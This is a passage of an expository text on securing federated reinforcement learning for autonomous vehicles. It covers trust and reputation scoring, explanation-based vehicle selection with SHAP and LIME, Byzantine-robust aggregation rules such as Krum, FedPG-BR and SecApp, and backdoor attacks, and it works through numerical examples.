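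The group's paper *Trust-driven reinforcement selection strategy for federated learning on IoT devices* shows the basic mechanism for the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of networked devices such as sensors and cameras. Each device's trust score depends on how much of its resources it uses during local training. Using far too little or far too much lowers the score. A device whose processor is nearly idle, for instance, may be skipping the training. An algorithm called DDQN-Trust then picks participants by trust score and energy level. Tariq and colleagues list the test data as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, so the shared model was for recognising images, not driving.

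DDQN, or double deep Q-network, estimates the same kind of function $Q$ as in the braking example. Here the state lists each candidate's trust score and battery level, and the action is a choice of participants. The reward could be the shared model's gain in accuracy minus a penalty for the time taken. A neural network estimates the return of each choice, and the algorithm usually picks the one with the highest estimate. The "double" version picks with one network and estimates the value with another, because using a single network for both tends to select choices whose value it has overestimated by chance.

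A learner that maximises the return can take into account how each choice of cars affects later rounds, which a simpler ranking by trust does not. Picking the same few excellent cars every time drains their batteries and teaches the shared model little about other roads. However, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten cars from 100 candidates, so designers have to simplify, for example by having the network estimate the value of one car at a time.

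### Three papers, two of them about vehicles

Rjoub, Bentahar and Abdel Wahab (2022) brought explanations into the trust score in *Explainable AI-based Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trusted Autonomous Driving*. According to a survey by Tariq and colleagues, the method determines the importance of each input and a trust value for each vehicle, and a trust-based deep reinforcement learner then selects the vehicles. The aim is to help new vehicles plan their trajectories and motion. Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues (2023) describe a similar aim in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* and say the explanation method is SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide an output among the inputs.

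The reinforcement learner therefore selects vehicles in the 2022 paper too. Neither survey specifies whether the trajectory model also learns from rewards. It could just as well learn from recorded trajectories, in which case "federated deep reinforcement learning" in the title would describe only the selection.

The same three researchers switched to another explanation method, LIME, in *Explainable Trust-aware Selection of Autonomous Vehicles Using LIME for One-Shot Federated Learning* (2023). They added a trust metric to a deep Q-learner that already used LIME to select vehicles. In one-shot federated learning, each vehicle uploads its model only once, so no later round can correct a bad choice. The server also has no earlier rounds to judge a vehicle by, unless it keeps records from other training jobs.

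Rjoub, Elmekki and colleagues (2025) returned from vehicles to IoT devices in *Enhanced Dynamic Deep Q-Network for Federated Learning scheduling policies on IoT devices*. Their reinforcement learner assigns training tasks under tight time limits. The system uses LIME as part of a trust assessment that it updates in real time.

| | 2022 paper | 2023 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Autonomous vehicles | Autonomous vehicles | IoT devices |
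| Explanation method | SHAP | LIME | LIME |
| Basis of selection | Trust value derived with the help of feature importance | Each vehicle's performance, assessed with LIME, plus a trust metric | Explanation-driven trust, energy and latency |
| Selecting agent | Trust-based deep reinforcement learner | Deep Q-learner | Dynamic deep Q-network |
| Data | Real-world data | Not named in the abstract | Not named in the abstract |
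| Compared with | Not named in the surveys | "The standard approach" | Conventional reinforcement learning and rule-of-thumb schedulers |
| Reported result | Superior performance | Better accuracy and reliability | Lower latency, better energy management and scalability |

The surveys and abstracts give no figures for these gains, nor do they separate the effect of the explanations from that of the other components. Separating them would require comparing the same selecting agent with and without LIME, and comparing both with a random choice of equally many vehicles. Explanations are not the only basis for selection. Fu and colleagues' server selects vehicles partly by reputation, and they use reinforcement learning to improve the driving itself.

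### How LIME explains one decision

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple linear formula. Suppose a car's policy brakes at $c^2/(2d)$, the deceleration that would just bring the closing speed $c$ to zero as the gap $d$ runs out. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, it brakes at 2.5 m/s². To explain that decision, LIME takes four steps:

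1. It perturbs the input. Here it makes five altered copies: closing speeds of 11 and 9 m/s at the same gap, and gaps of 22, 18 and 40 m at the same closing speed.
2. It queries the policy on each copy. The answers are 3.03, 2.03, 2.27, 2.78 and 1.25 m/s².
3. It weights the copies by their closeness to the original. A common choice is $\pi_i=e^{-D_i^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D_i$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. If 1 m/s of closing speed and 2 m of gap each count as one unit of distance and $\sigma=2$, the four near copies get a weight of 0.78. The copy at 40 m is ten units away and gets practically zero.
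4. It fits a linear formula to the answers. Writing $z_i$ for the copies, $x$ for the original input and $f$ for the policy, it chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i)-w_0-w\cdot(z_i-x)\big)^2 .$$

For closing speeds $c$ near 10 m/s and gaps $d$ near 20 m, braking is roughly $2.53+0.50\,(c-10)-0.13\,(d-20)$ m/s². Each extra 1 m/s of closing speed adds 0.50 m/s² of braking, and each extra metre of gap reduces it by 0.13 m/s².

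Step 3 has a large effect on the coefficients. If the copy at 40 m counted as much as the others, the coefficient for the gap would shrink by half, to −0.07, although the policy is the same. The formula also holds only near the decision it explains. At a gap of 60 m, the coefficient for closing speed is 0.17 instead of 0.50, so characterising a whole vehicle this way requires explaining many of its decisions and combining the results.

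LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it only has to run the policy, so a server could apply it to each car's uploaded weights, using situations of its own choice. But secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing each car's weights. If the cars instead run LIME on their own records and send only the coefficients, the weights can stay hidden, but the server has to trust the coefficients it receives. The coefficients can also reveal information, since Rjoub and colleagues mention that explanations can be used to learn about a model's training data.

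### From an explanation to a trust score

Grading a vehicle by its list of coefficients requires deciding what a trustworthy list looks like. *XAI-Driven Client Selection for Federated Learning in Scalable 6G Network Slicing* (Chiarani, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 paper's rule as scoring each vehicle and choosing those with the highest scores. When Chiarani, Roy and colleagues ran that rule themselves, the system had to exchange the clients' scores as well as importance values averaged over all clients. This suggests, but does not establish, that the score compared each client with the average.

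Suppose it does for the braking policy. A change of one unit in closing speed (1 m/s) shifts the braking by 0.50, and a change of one unit in the gap (2 m) shifts it by about 0.25, so closing speed has 67% of the influence and the gap 33%. If these are also the fleet averages, the car scores 100% for agreement. A car that has learned to drive on ice may depend more on the gap, with 60% of the influence from the gap and 40% from closing speed, and it scores 73%. If a car's policy brakes half as hard as it should in every situation, both coefficients halve but the shares stay at 67% and 33%, so this dangerous policy scores 100%. Agreement in the shares is therefore very weak evidence that a policy is good.

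Chiarani and colleagues propose a different rule, for a task that has nothing to do with driving. Their clients are control units in a mobile-phone network that predict processor load from traffic, signal quality and antenna use. In place of LIME, which they call much slower, they use *integrated gradients*. The difference in speed is easy to believe. The standard LIME software runs the model on 5,000 altered copies per explanation by default, so the 150 samples that each of their clients explains would take 750,000 runs. Integrated gradients starts from an input of zeros and adds up the model's sensitivity to input $j$ on the way to the actual input $x$:

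$$IG_j(x)=x_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

For each input, each client averages the absolute values over its samples, then scales the averages into shares that add up to 1. The server averages these shares across clients and divides the places among the inputs in proportion. If three inputs have average shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and there are five places, two go to the clients that rank highest on the first input, two to those that rank highest on the second and one to the client that ranks highest on the third. This spreads the places more widely than a single score would.

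Training with five of the ten clients in each round converged in fewer rounds than training with all ten. It also converged slightly faster than the highest-score rule, which the researchers ran with integrated gradients too, to keep the comparison fair. However, the evidence is thin because they list a single random seed, the network has only 23 adjustable weights, and they did not try five clients picked at random. Some of the saving in time and communication would come from halving the number of clients, whichever five took part.

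A faulty sensor can also raise a feature's share. All clients explain the same freshly distributed model, so their shares differ only because their data do. Suppose the model is the linear braking policy with $\theta_1=0.1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap contributes $0.1\times20=2.0$ and the closing speed 2.5 in absolute terms, so the gap's share is 44%. If a car's distance sensor is stuck at 60 m, the gap contributes 6.0 and its share rises to 71%. That car would rank near the top for the gap and be selected because of the fault.

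### Scoring a vehicle by its track record

A reputation score avoids the question of what an explanation should look like and counts how often a vehicle's participation went well. The common *beta* formula is

$$R=\frac{g+1}{g+b+2},$$

where $g$ is the number of good rounds and $b$ the number of bad ones. It has a simple derivation. If each round goes well with some unknown probability, and all probabilities from 0 to 1 seem equally likely beforehand, then $R$ is the expected value of that probability after the observed rounds. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes the remaining uncertainty.

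A vehicle with 18 good and 2 bad rounds scores 19/22, or about 0.86, whether the bad rounds were early or the two most recent. But two recent bad rounds may mean that a sensor has just failed. The usual remedy is to give older rounds less weight. Each round counts for $\lambda^k$ instead of 1, where $k$ is its age in rounds and $\lambda$ is a number below 1. With $\lambda=0.8$, the vehicle scores 0.85 if the bad rounds were early and 0.60 if they were the two most recent.

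Fading caps the total evidence at $1/(1-0.8)=5$ rounds' worth, so a car with a thousand good rounds scores 6/7, no more than a car with five good rounds under the original formula. Fading also helps an attacker who behaves well for a while, sends harmful updates and then behaves well again, which Tariq and colleagues list as an on-off attack. For example, the vehicle whose score fell to 0.60 is back above 0.80 after seven good rounds. Slower fading makes the attacker wait longer, but it also makes the server slower to notice a broken sensor.

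These calculations do not define what counts as a good round. DDQN-Trust measures resource use, which may expose a car that skips its training but not one that completes its training on false sensor readings. Other systems measure the quality of the trained model or use other participants' opinions. *Reputation-Driven Asynchronous Federated Learning for Enhanced Trajectory Prediction with Blockchain* (2024) combines reputation with a blockchain, a shared log that no single party can rewrite. The log protects recorded scores from tampering but cannot correct a score that was wrong when it was recorded.

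### Newcomers and fake identities

A car with no history scores $1/2$, and so does a car with ten good and ten bad rounds, though the server has far more data on the second. The standard deviation of the beta distribution is 0.29 for the new car and 0.10 for the other, but a server that uses only $R$ treats them the same. If it accepts only cars that score above 0.6, a new car is always excluded and can never complete the one good round that would raise its score to 0.67.

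To get around this "cold start" problem, Tariq and colleagues suggest contract theory, the economics of designing terms for people whose quality is hard to observe. Deposits might also help. One scheme in their survey, designed partly to guard against dropouts and poisoning, requires deposits from untrusted clients up to three times as large as those from trusted ones, and newcomers could join on similar terms. Reserving a few places for newcomers would be simpler. The cold start is also the best argument for using explanations, because a server can explain a newcomer's first model before the car has any track record. The server would still need a better test than agreement with the fleet, and an attacker may be able to make a harmful model's explanation look normal.

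A high starting score for newcomers encourages *whitewashing*, which means registering a low-scoring car under a new name to reset its score. A car with two good and eight bad rounds scores 0.25, but if its owner can re-register it, its score rises to 0.5. Replacing the 2 in the formula with 5 lowers the starting score to 0.2, so a new name no longer raises this car's score. But an honest newcomer then scores only 0.6 after five good rounds instead of 0.86.

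In a *Sybil attack*, one person runs many identities at once. These fake cars can crowd honest ones out of the selection and, if the system counts participants' opinions of each other, ruin an honest car's reputation. If 50 fake cars each report one bad round with the vehicle that had 18 good rounds and 2 bad ones, its score falls from 0.86 to 19/72, or 0.26. Certificates tied to physical cars make both attacks expensive, because each new identity requires another car. The certificates do not stop real owners from colluding, and they need an issuer who won't give a car a new certificate just because its owner asks.

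### Honest vehicles on unusual roads

Selection can harm the policy even without an attacker. Suppose the server counts a round as good if a car's update improves the policy on a set of test scenarios, most of them on dry roads. A car that drives on ice has 12 good rounds out of 20 and scores 13/22, or 0.59. A car with a slightly faulty sensor on dry roads has 15 and scores 0.73. With a cut-off at 0.7, the server keeps the faulty car and drops the honest one, which was the fleet's only source of experience on ice.

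The exclusion then reinforces itself. The shared policy learns only from dry roads, so it suits ice less and less. If the excluded car is selected again, its local training has to pull the policy further from what works on dry roads, and its update does even worse in the test. A score based on agreement between explanations has the same flaw, as seen in the 73% for the icy car.

Selection criteria unrelated to trust can also exclude some vehicles. Tariq and colleagues warn that selection by threshold can under-represent or entirely exclude some clients, such as those with slow connections. A car with a slow connection is often on a remote road. If applied to vehicles, a scheduler that minimises latency, like the one in the 2025 paper, could therefore remove mountain and country driving from the training, even if every car had a perfect reputation.

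Several remedies exist, and none needs explanations. One selection method in the survey by Tariq and colleagues guarantees clients fair participation over the long run. Another scheme keeps clients with low reputations but gives their updates less weight. It did about 17% better than the standard baseline in a network of 100 participants with dissimilar data. However, a low weight for the car on icy roads would still leave the policy short of experience on ice. FedDIA instead gives extra weight to clients in difficult environments, but it depends on those clients reporting their returns accurately.

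For driving, it would probably work better to compare each car only with others in the same conditions. The server could reserve seven places for cars on dry roads, two for cars on wet roads and one for a car on ice. If a car's updates were much worse than those of other cars on ice, that would then be a good reason to suspect it. This method needs enough cars in each group for a comparison, and every car has to disclose its driving conditions, which reveals something about where it has been.

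## Filtering out harmful updates before they are averaged

Choosing cars carefully does not keep out every harmful update, because a hacker can take over a car with a good record and a sensor can fail between rounds. The server can also compare the updates with one another before combining them, which FedAvg does not do. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that with any weighted average, a single participant who knows the other updates can set the result to any value. *Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a minority of participants. Such rules require access to each individual update, which plain secure aggregation prevents.

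### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

The usual threat model has an honest server and an attacker who controls some of the cars. Researchers call those cars *Byzantine*, a term from distributed computing for participants that may do anything, through malice or malfunction. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) also allows for cars that misbehave in only some rounds.

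Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the experience a car trains on, and the car then computes a misleading update from it. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, which gives more control because the update need not be one that any driving experience could produce. Some attackers can see every car's update, while others see only the updates of the cars they control.

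In their motorway study, Zhang and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker who knows all trajectories, all updates, the aggregation rule and the global policy, and can tamper with the simulated environments. The defender does not know which cars are hostile or how many there are.

Most published attacks aim to make the policy perform badly. A *backdoor* instead leaves the policy behaving normally until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Defences against both usually assume that hostile cars are a minority, and Zhang and colleagues consider a hostile majority unlikely in practice. That is plausible if an attacker has to break into cars one at a time, but less so if the whole fleet runs the same software with the same flaw.

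### Five updates, one of them hostile

Suppose five cars each send a gradient for $\theta_2$, the weight that sets how hard the policy brakes for a given closing speed. Four honest cars send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a hostile one sends −6. The mean is −0.34, so with a learning rate of 0.1, $\theta_2$ falls from 0.50 to 0.466 when it should have risen. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, every car then brakes at 2.33 m/s² instead of the 3.0 m/s² that a gradient of 1.0 would have given.

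Three older rules, all designed for labelled data, avoid this:

- The *median* takes the middle value, 1.0.
- The *trimmed mean* removes equally many of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest. Without −6 and 1.3, the average is 1.0.
- *Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one car's update whole. If at most $f$ of $n$ cars are hostile, it adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest sum. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, two neighbours count. The sums for the honest cars are 0.05, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.13, and the sum for the hostile car is 96.61, so Krum picks 1.0.

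The rules differ more when a policy has many weights, as real ones do. The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately, so the result may resemble no car's update. If three honest cars send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0) and the policy does not change in that round. Krum avoids such mixtures by selecting one car's update, but with ten cars it discards the other nine.

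No rule can remove the harm completely. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied $K$ machines with $n$ data points each, a share $\alpha$ of them hostile. They showed that, for a well-behaved class of problems, no algorithm can achieve an error smaller than about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big).$$

With 20% hostile machines, the bracketed term is 0.52 for ten machines and 0.23 for a thousand. It never falls below 0.2, because averaging over more honest machines reduces the noise but not the effect of the attack. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) establishes a similar unavoidable penalty for federated Q-learning and gives a method that comes close to the limit.

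### Why reinforcement learning makes filtering harder

As long as hostile cars are a minority, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values. This is reassuring only if the honest values are close together. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two hostile ones are −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which comes from an honest car but has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

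Honest updates in reinforcement learning scatter in this way because each comes from a limited number of trajectories with late rewards. This scatter can break Krum's guarantee, which holds only if the typical noise in an honest update, multiplied by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$, is smaller than the true gradient. For ten cars of which two are hostile, the factor in Blanchard and colleagues' formula is 6. If the noise in a single trajectory's gradient is ten times as large as the true gradient, each car has to average more than 3,600 trajectories per round to meet the condition. Near the end of training the gradient shrinks towards zero, so the condition eventually fails for any fixed number of trajectories.

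Fan and colleagues add that the distribution of trajectories changes with the policy. In supervised learning, an engineer can measure once how much honest updates usually differ. Honest updates to a braking policy may differ widely while the cars still crash often and differ less once crashes are rare, so a rejection limit that suits round 10 may be wrong in round 1,000.

According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the median and the trimmed mean can also grow with the square root of the number of weights in the network. The braking network in the motorway study has about 133,000 weights, so that factor is about 365 in the worst case.

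A filter based only on distance can also reject updates from an honest car on an icy road, just as selection by trust score can. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers agents with different rewards and no central server, cites a proof that learning optimal policies is generally impossible when some agents are hostile. A hostile agent can behave exactly like an honest one with unusual rewards, so the two can't be distinguished by their updates.

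### FedPG-BR, a filter for policy gradients

Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR specifically for federated reinforcement learning. The server first finds every update that has more than half of all updates within a set distance of it. It averages those updates and takes the update nearest to that average as the centre. It then averages all updates within the set distance of the centre. In the example, with a distance of 0.5, the four honest updates qualify, their mean is 1.075, the centre is 1.1 and the result is 1.075. Unlike Krum, the filter keeps the updates from all four honest cars.

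The distance limit depends on $\sigma$, the largest possible gap between the gradient from one trajectory and the true gradient. The server first tries a narrow limit, which shrinks as the cars average more trajectories. If that limit would exclude too many cars, the server uses $2\sigma$ instead. Any hostile update that still passes is at most $3\sigma$ from the true gradient. The server then applies variance reduction, which keeps the noise small enough for the filter to be useful.

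In tests on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, three of ten agents were faulty or hostile. When these agents took random actions, ordinary federated policy gradient did not learn at all, while FedPG-BR learned about as well as it did with ten honest agents. FedPG-BR did only slightly worse against attackers who knew how the filter worked and tried to stay just inside its limits.

Four years later, however, Fang and colleagues devised an attack that reduced FedPG-BR's reward on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, from 500 to 101.4 when 30% of agents were hostile. Attackers who saw only their own agents' updates still reduced it to 242.6. These results are consistent with the theorem behind FedPG-BR, which bounds the error in each round in terms of $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is large compared with the gradient, an error within that bound can still reverse the direction of learning.

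Fang and colleagues propose an *ensemble* as a defence. The server divides the agents into groups, trains a separate policy in each group with a robust aggregation rule, and lets the trained policies vote on every action. With five groups, the CartPole score under the same attack returned to 500. Their theorem guarantees much less than this. If all five policies agree on an action, the vote is certain to stay the same only with up to two hostile agents in total, and the experiment had nine.

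Braking is a continuous quantity, so the ensemble uses a kind of median instead of a vote, and the guarantee becomes a limit on how far the action can move:

$$\frac{2w\,(K_g-n')}{K_g-2n'},$$

where $K_g$ is the number of groups, $n'$ the number of hostile agents and $w$ the largest difference between one policy's action and the ensemble's action before the attack. With five groups and $w=0.5$ m/s², one hostile car can change the braking by at most 1.33 m/s² and two by at most 3.0 m/s². A change of 3.0 m/s² could easily cause a collision. The approach also leaves each policy with a fifth of the fleet's experience and makes every car run five networks.

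Zheng and Chen (2026) found in *When to Intervene?* that the median, the trimmed mean, FedPG-BR and the ensemble all lose reward on simple control tasks when a third of the agents are hostile.

### SecApp's majority filter and history filter

SecApp is the defence that Zhang and colleagues developed for their motorway study. It begins as FedPG-BR does. The majority filter keeps update $\mu_k$ if more than half of the $K$ updates lie within a threshold $\psi$ of it:

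$$\big|\{j:\lVert\mu_j-\mu_k\rVert\le\psi\}\big|>\tfrac{K}{2}.$$

The server then picks the centre $\mu_c$, the kept update nearest to the mean of those kept. The last step is new. Instead of measuring distances from the centre, the history filter measures them from $\mu_{\text{prev}}$, the aggregate of the previous round, and accepts every update for which

$$\lVert\mu_k-\mu_{\text{prev}}\rVert\le\lambda\,\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{\text{prev}}\rVert .$$

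The scaling factor $\lambda$ sets how much further an update may be from the previous aggregate than the centre is. The server averages all accepted updates.

In the example, let $\psi=0.5$, $\mu_{\text{prev}}=0.8$ and $\lambda=2$. The honest updates are at most 0.4 apart, so each has four of the five updates within the threshold $\psi$, counting itself. The hostile update has only itself within the threshold, so it fails. The centre is 1.1, which is 0.3 from the previous aggregate, so the history filter accepts updates within $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ of that aggregate. The honest updates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 away and pass, while the hostile update, −6, is 6.8 away and fails. Averaging the four honest updates gives 1.075.

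With $\lambda=50$, the limit is 15 and the hostile update passes the history filter. It failed the majority filter, but that filter affects only the choice of centre, and the history filter tests every update, including those that failed. The average is again −0.34.

The use of history also means that a single failure can repeat itself in later rounds. With $\lambda=10$, the limit in the example is 3.0, which still excludes −6. But suppose a hostile update has slipped through and the previous aggregate is −0.34. The centre is now 1.44 away from that aggregate, so the limit rises to 14.4. An update of −6 is 5.66 away from the aggregate and passes. The average is again −0.34, and the same thing happens in the next round. FedPG-BR avoids this weakness because it uses a fixed distance from the centre. Zhang and colleagues' measured error rates suggest that the problem did not occur in their runs,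 since SecApp accepted at most 2.0% of hostile updates and rejected at most 3.8% of honest ones.

### Ten agents on a simulated motorway

Zhang and colleagues used drone recordings of traffic on a stretch of Interstate 695 in Baltimore to build HighwayDT, a *digital twin*, meaning a simulation based on data from the real road and kept in line with it. They calibrated its model of how drivers follow one another and varied the noise, starting positions and manoeuvres to produce many scenarios. In the test scenarios, a leading vehicle brakes to a stop, and the vehicles behind it have to stop without hitting anything. The policy controls three of these following vehicles.

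Ten agents trained for 2,000 rounds, each using 512 trajectories per round. In the default setup, two of the ten were hostile. The researchers measured the no-collision rate in more than 50,000 scenarios, excluding physically impossible ones.

Without an attack or variance reduction, the robust rules scored close to FedAvg's 82.62%, with 81.41% for Krum, 84.40% for the median and 85.08% for the trimmed mean. With variance reduction and still no attack, every federated rule reached 100.0%. The attacked runs also used variance reduction, so the baseline for the results below is 100.0%. The attacks range from crude noise to updates that an attacker shapes to resemble honest ones, and the "Adaptive" attacker knows the server's rule.

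| No-collision rate (%) | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | FedPG-BR | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 14.97 | 7.05 | 7.05 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random | 14.25 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| History | 8.43 | 100.0 | 14.88 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MPAF | 10.91 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 13.26 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FTI | 12.47 | 14.01 | 8.36 | 11.02 | 10.14 | 100.0 |
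| MinMax | 12.73 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.69 | 13.76 | 100.0 |
| MinSum | 10.29 | 13.77 | 100.0 | 9.49 | 14.19 | 100.0 |
| Adaptive | 14.49 | 11.49 | 7.11 | 13.68 | 8.97 | 100.0 |

With two hostile agents in ten, FedAvg, which has no defence, fell to between 8% and 15%, far below the 73.45% of a car that trained alone. Six further defences from supervised learning also failed against several of the eight attacks. The best of them, FLAME and DeepSight, kept 100.0% against five. SecApp kept 100.0% against all eight and against two more that are particularly hard to detect. Its aggregation took only 10 seconds of computing across all 2,000 rounds.

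The history filter provides most of the protection. When the researchers removed it and averaged every update that passed the majority filter, the rate stayed at 100.0% only against random noise and fell below 30% against the other seven attacks. When they removed the majority filter and kept the history filter, three attacks succeeded.

Every figure in the table is either 100.0% or below 15%. It seems that a policy in this task either learns to brake or does not, so a score of 100.0% gives no idea of how close SecApp came to failing. The researchers' tests with other scaling factors are more informative:

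| Scaling factor $\lambda$ | Attacks (of eight) with a no-collision rate of 100.0% | Lowest rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 11.23% |
| 1 | 4 | 12.34% |
| 10 (default) | 8 | 100.0% |
| 100 | 6 | 22.54% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 18.49% |

The threshold $\psi$ must be chosen with similar care. SecApp withstood all eight attacks at its default of 1 but none at 0.1, where the rate was only 82.14% even without an attack. At 5, the MinSum attack reduced the rate to 34.60%. Yet Zhang and colleagues chose 5 when they applied SecApp to a different task, deciding which files a mobile-phone network should store locally. Good settings evidently do not carry over between tasks, and a manufacturer would have to find them without knowing which attack to expect. The researchers also tried a scaling factor that adjusts itself during training, which worked against the two attacks for which they report results.

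SecApp kept 100.0% with up to 40% of the agents hostile, but failed once hostile agents were the majority. In the example, this failure occurs if three hostile cars send −6 and the two honest ones send 0.9 and 1.0. Only the hostile updates pass the majority filter, so the centre is −6. The history filter's limit then becomes 13.6, all five updates pass it, and the average is −3.22.

Hostile cars can make up half or more of a round even when they are a small minority of the fleet. In the study, the same two agents out of ten were hostile throughout. Suppose a server instead draws ten cars at random for each round from a large fleet in which 20% are hostile. In about 3.3% of rounds, or 66 out of 2,000, at least five of the ten will be hostile and the honest cars will have no majority. When no update has a majority within the threshold $\psi$, Zhang and colleagues suggest raising $\psi$ until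 one does. In an evenly split round, this may let the hostile updates in. Rounds without an honest majority become much rarer if the server draws more cars per round.

The attacks may also have been too easy to spot. SecApp filtered out 99.9% of the Adaptive attacker's updates, a higher share than for any other attack. An attacker who understood the filter well would presumably send updates that pass it more often, even if each did less damage. The study also left out the attack that broke FedPG-BR on CartPole, although Minghong Fang is an author of both papers. That attack worked even though FedPG-BR had withstood the attacks its own designers tried.

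Even if the experiment had used better attacks, the result would apply only to a narrow task. The policy controls only acceleration, receives eight accurate numbers instead of camera images, and never encounters a pedestrian, a junction or a car cutting in. The training and test scenarios come from the same digital twin of one road. Because all the agents drive on that road, their honest updates probably differ much less than those of a fleet spread over cities, motorways and icy roads. A more varied fleet would need a larger $\psi$ to avoid rejecting honest updates, but a larger $\psi$ let the MinSum attack through.

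### What convergence to a stationary point guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that SecApp converges if fewer than half of the agents are hostile. Fan and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem for FedPG-BR in 2021, although Zhang and colleagues call their analysis the first of its kind. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) extended such guarantees to agents without a central server, which SecApp requires.

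In the notation used so far, the theorem reads

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{8\tau\,\big(J^\star-J(\theta_0)\big)}{T\,B^{1/3}}+16\psi^2+\frac{512\,\sigma^2 C}{B}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $B$ is the number of trajectories per agent in each round, $\tau$ is a constant that describes how smoothly the return changes with the weights, and $C$ is a factor that grows slowly with $B$ and the number of agents. The left-hand side is the expected squared length of the gradient for the policy from a randomly chosen round. If this value is near zero, the policy is close to a stationary point.

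The earlier example of an obstacle in the middle of the road shows why such a policy may still be unsafe. The return for steering value $u$ was $-(u^2-1)^2$. Its gradient is zero at −1 and +1, where the car passes safely, but also at 0, where the car hits the obstacle. A policy that steers straight ahead therefore satisfies the theorem. Zhang and colleagues are right that, for returns with such a complicated shape, a stationary point is the best that a proof of this kind can offer. But an assessor needs to know how the car drives after learning has settled down, which the proof does not show.

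The bound is also loose, and more training rounds shrink only its first term. The theorem sets $\psi$ to $2\sigma\sqrt{C/B}$, so the other two terms add up to $576\,\sigma^2C/B$. With ten agents and 512 trajectories, as in the experiment, this is about $17.7\,\sigma^2$. The gradient could still be about four times as long as the largest error in any single trajectory's gradient, so the bound rules out very little. Even a million trajectories per agent and round would leave about $0.02\,\sigma^2$. With the experiment's numbers and 20% hostile agents, the corresponding terms in FedPG-BR's theorem come to about $0.3\,\sigma^2$. This older guarantee is much tighter, although FedPG-BR did worse in the tests.

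The proof does not fully cover the settings in the experiment either. It requires a scaling factor small enough that every accepted update lies within $\psi$ of the centre, a condition FedPG-BR imposes directly. With $\psi=1$ and $\lambda=10$, this holds only in rounds where the centre is within 0.09 of the previous aggregate. The proof also assumes that all honest agents drive in the same environment. The theorem therefore does not explain SecApp's experimental result of 100.0%.

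### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is harder to find than general sabotage because a policy that misbehaves only after a rare trigger can pass ordinary driving tests. Zhang and colleagues adapted three backdoor attacks from other reinforcement learning tasks. The trigger worked in 82% to 90% of cases with FedAvg, 6% to 10% with the plain median, and about 3% with SecApp. The no-collision rate was 100.0% with both the median and SecApp.

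However, anyone who tested the finished policy would have noticed these attacks, because with FedAvg they reduced the no-collision rate to between 13.50% and 27.42%. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would leave ordinary braking unchanged. The updates would then probably look more like honest ones and be harder to filter out. The motorway results do not cover that case.

Work on labelled data suggests that backdoors deserve attention. Many tests of backdoor defences use an artificial trigger, such as a coloured patch in the corner of an image. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) instead uses natural features, such as sunglasses on a face, and keeps the hostile updates close to the honest ones. These backdoors had high success rates against FedAvg, the trimmed mean, a variant of Krum, FLAME and another filter, while accuracy on normal images hardly changed. The paper concludes that testing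 only with artificial patches can make a defence look stronger than it is. The eight-number braking state cannot contain such a visual trigger, but a policy that drives from camera images would be exposed to one.

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by a vehicle's position. The attacked model learns from labelled data to detect threats, not to drive. Defenders do not know the trigger values in advance, so they must observe for a long time to notice the attack. If a driving policy took the vehicle's position as an input, someone could tie a backdoor to a single junction in the same way, and tests anywhere else would show nothing unusual.

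## Explaining why the policy acts as it does

A policy can be hard to understand even when every vehicle sent honest updates. It is a neural network with many thousands of weights, and no single weight holds a rule such as "brake earlier on wet roads". After a crash, an investigator can reproduce a braking decision by feeding the recorded state into the same version of the policy, but this does not explain why the policy made that decision.

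*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. Even a question about a single action, such as "why did the car brake?", can mean several things.

### Three questions about one decision

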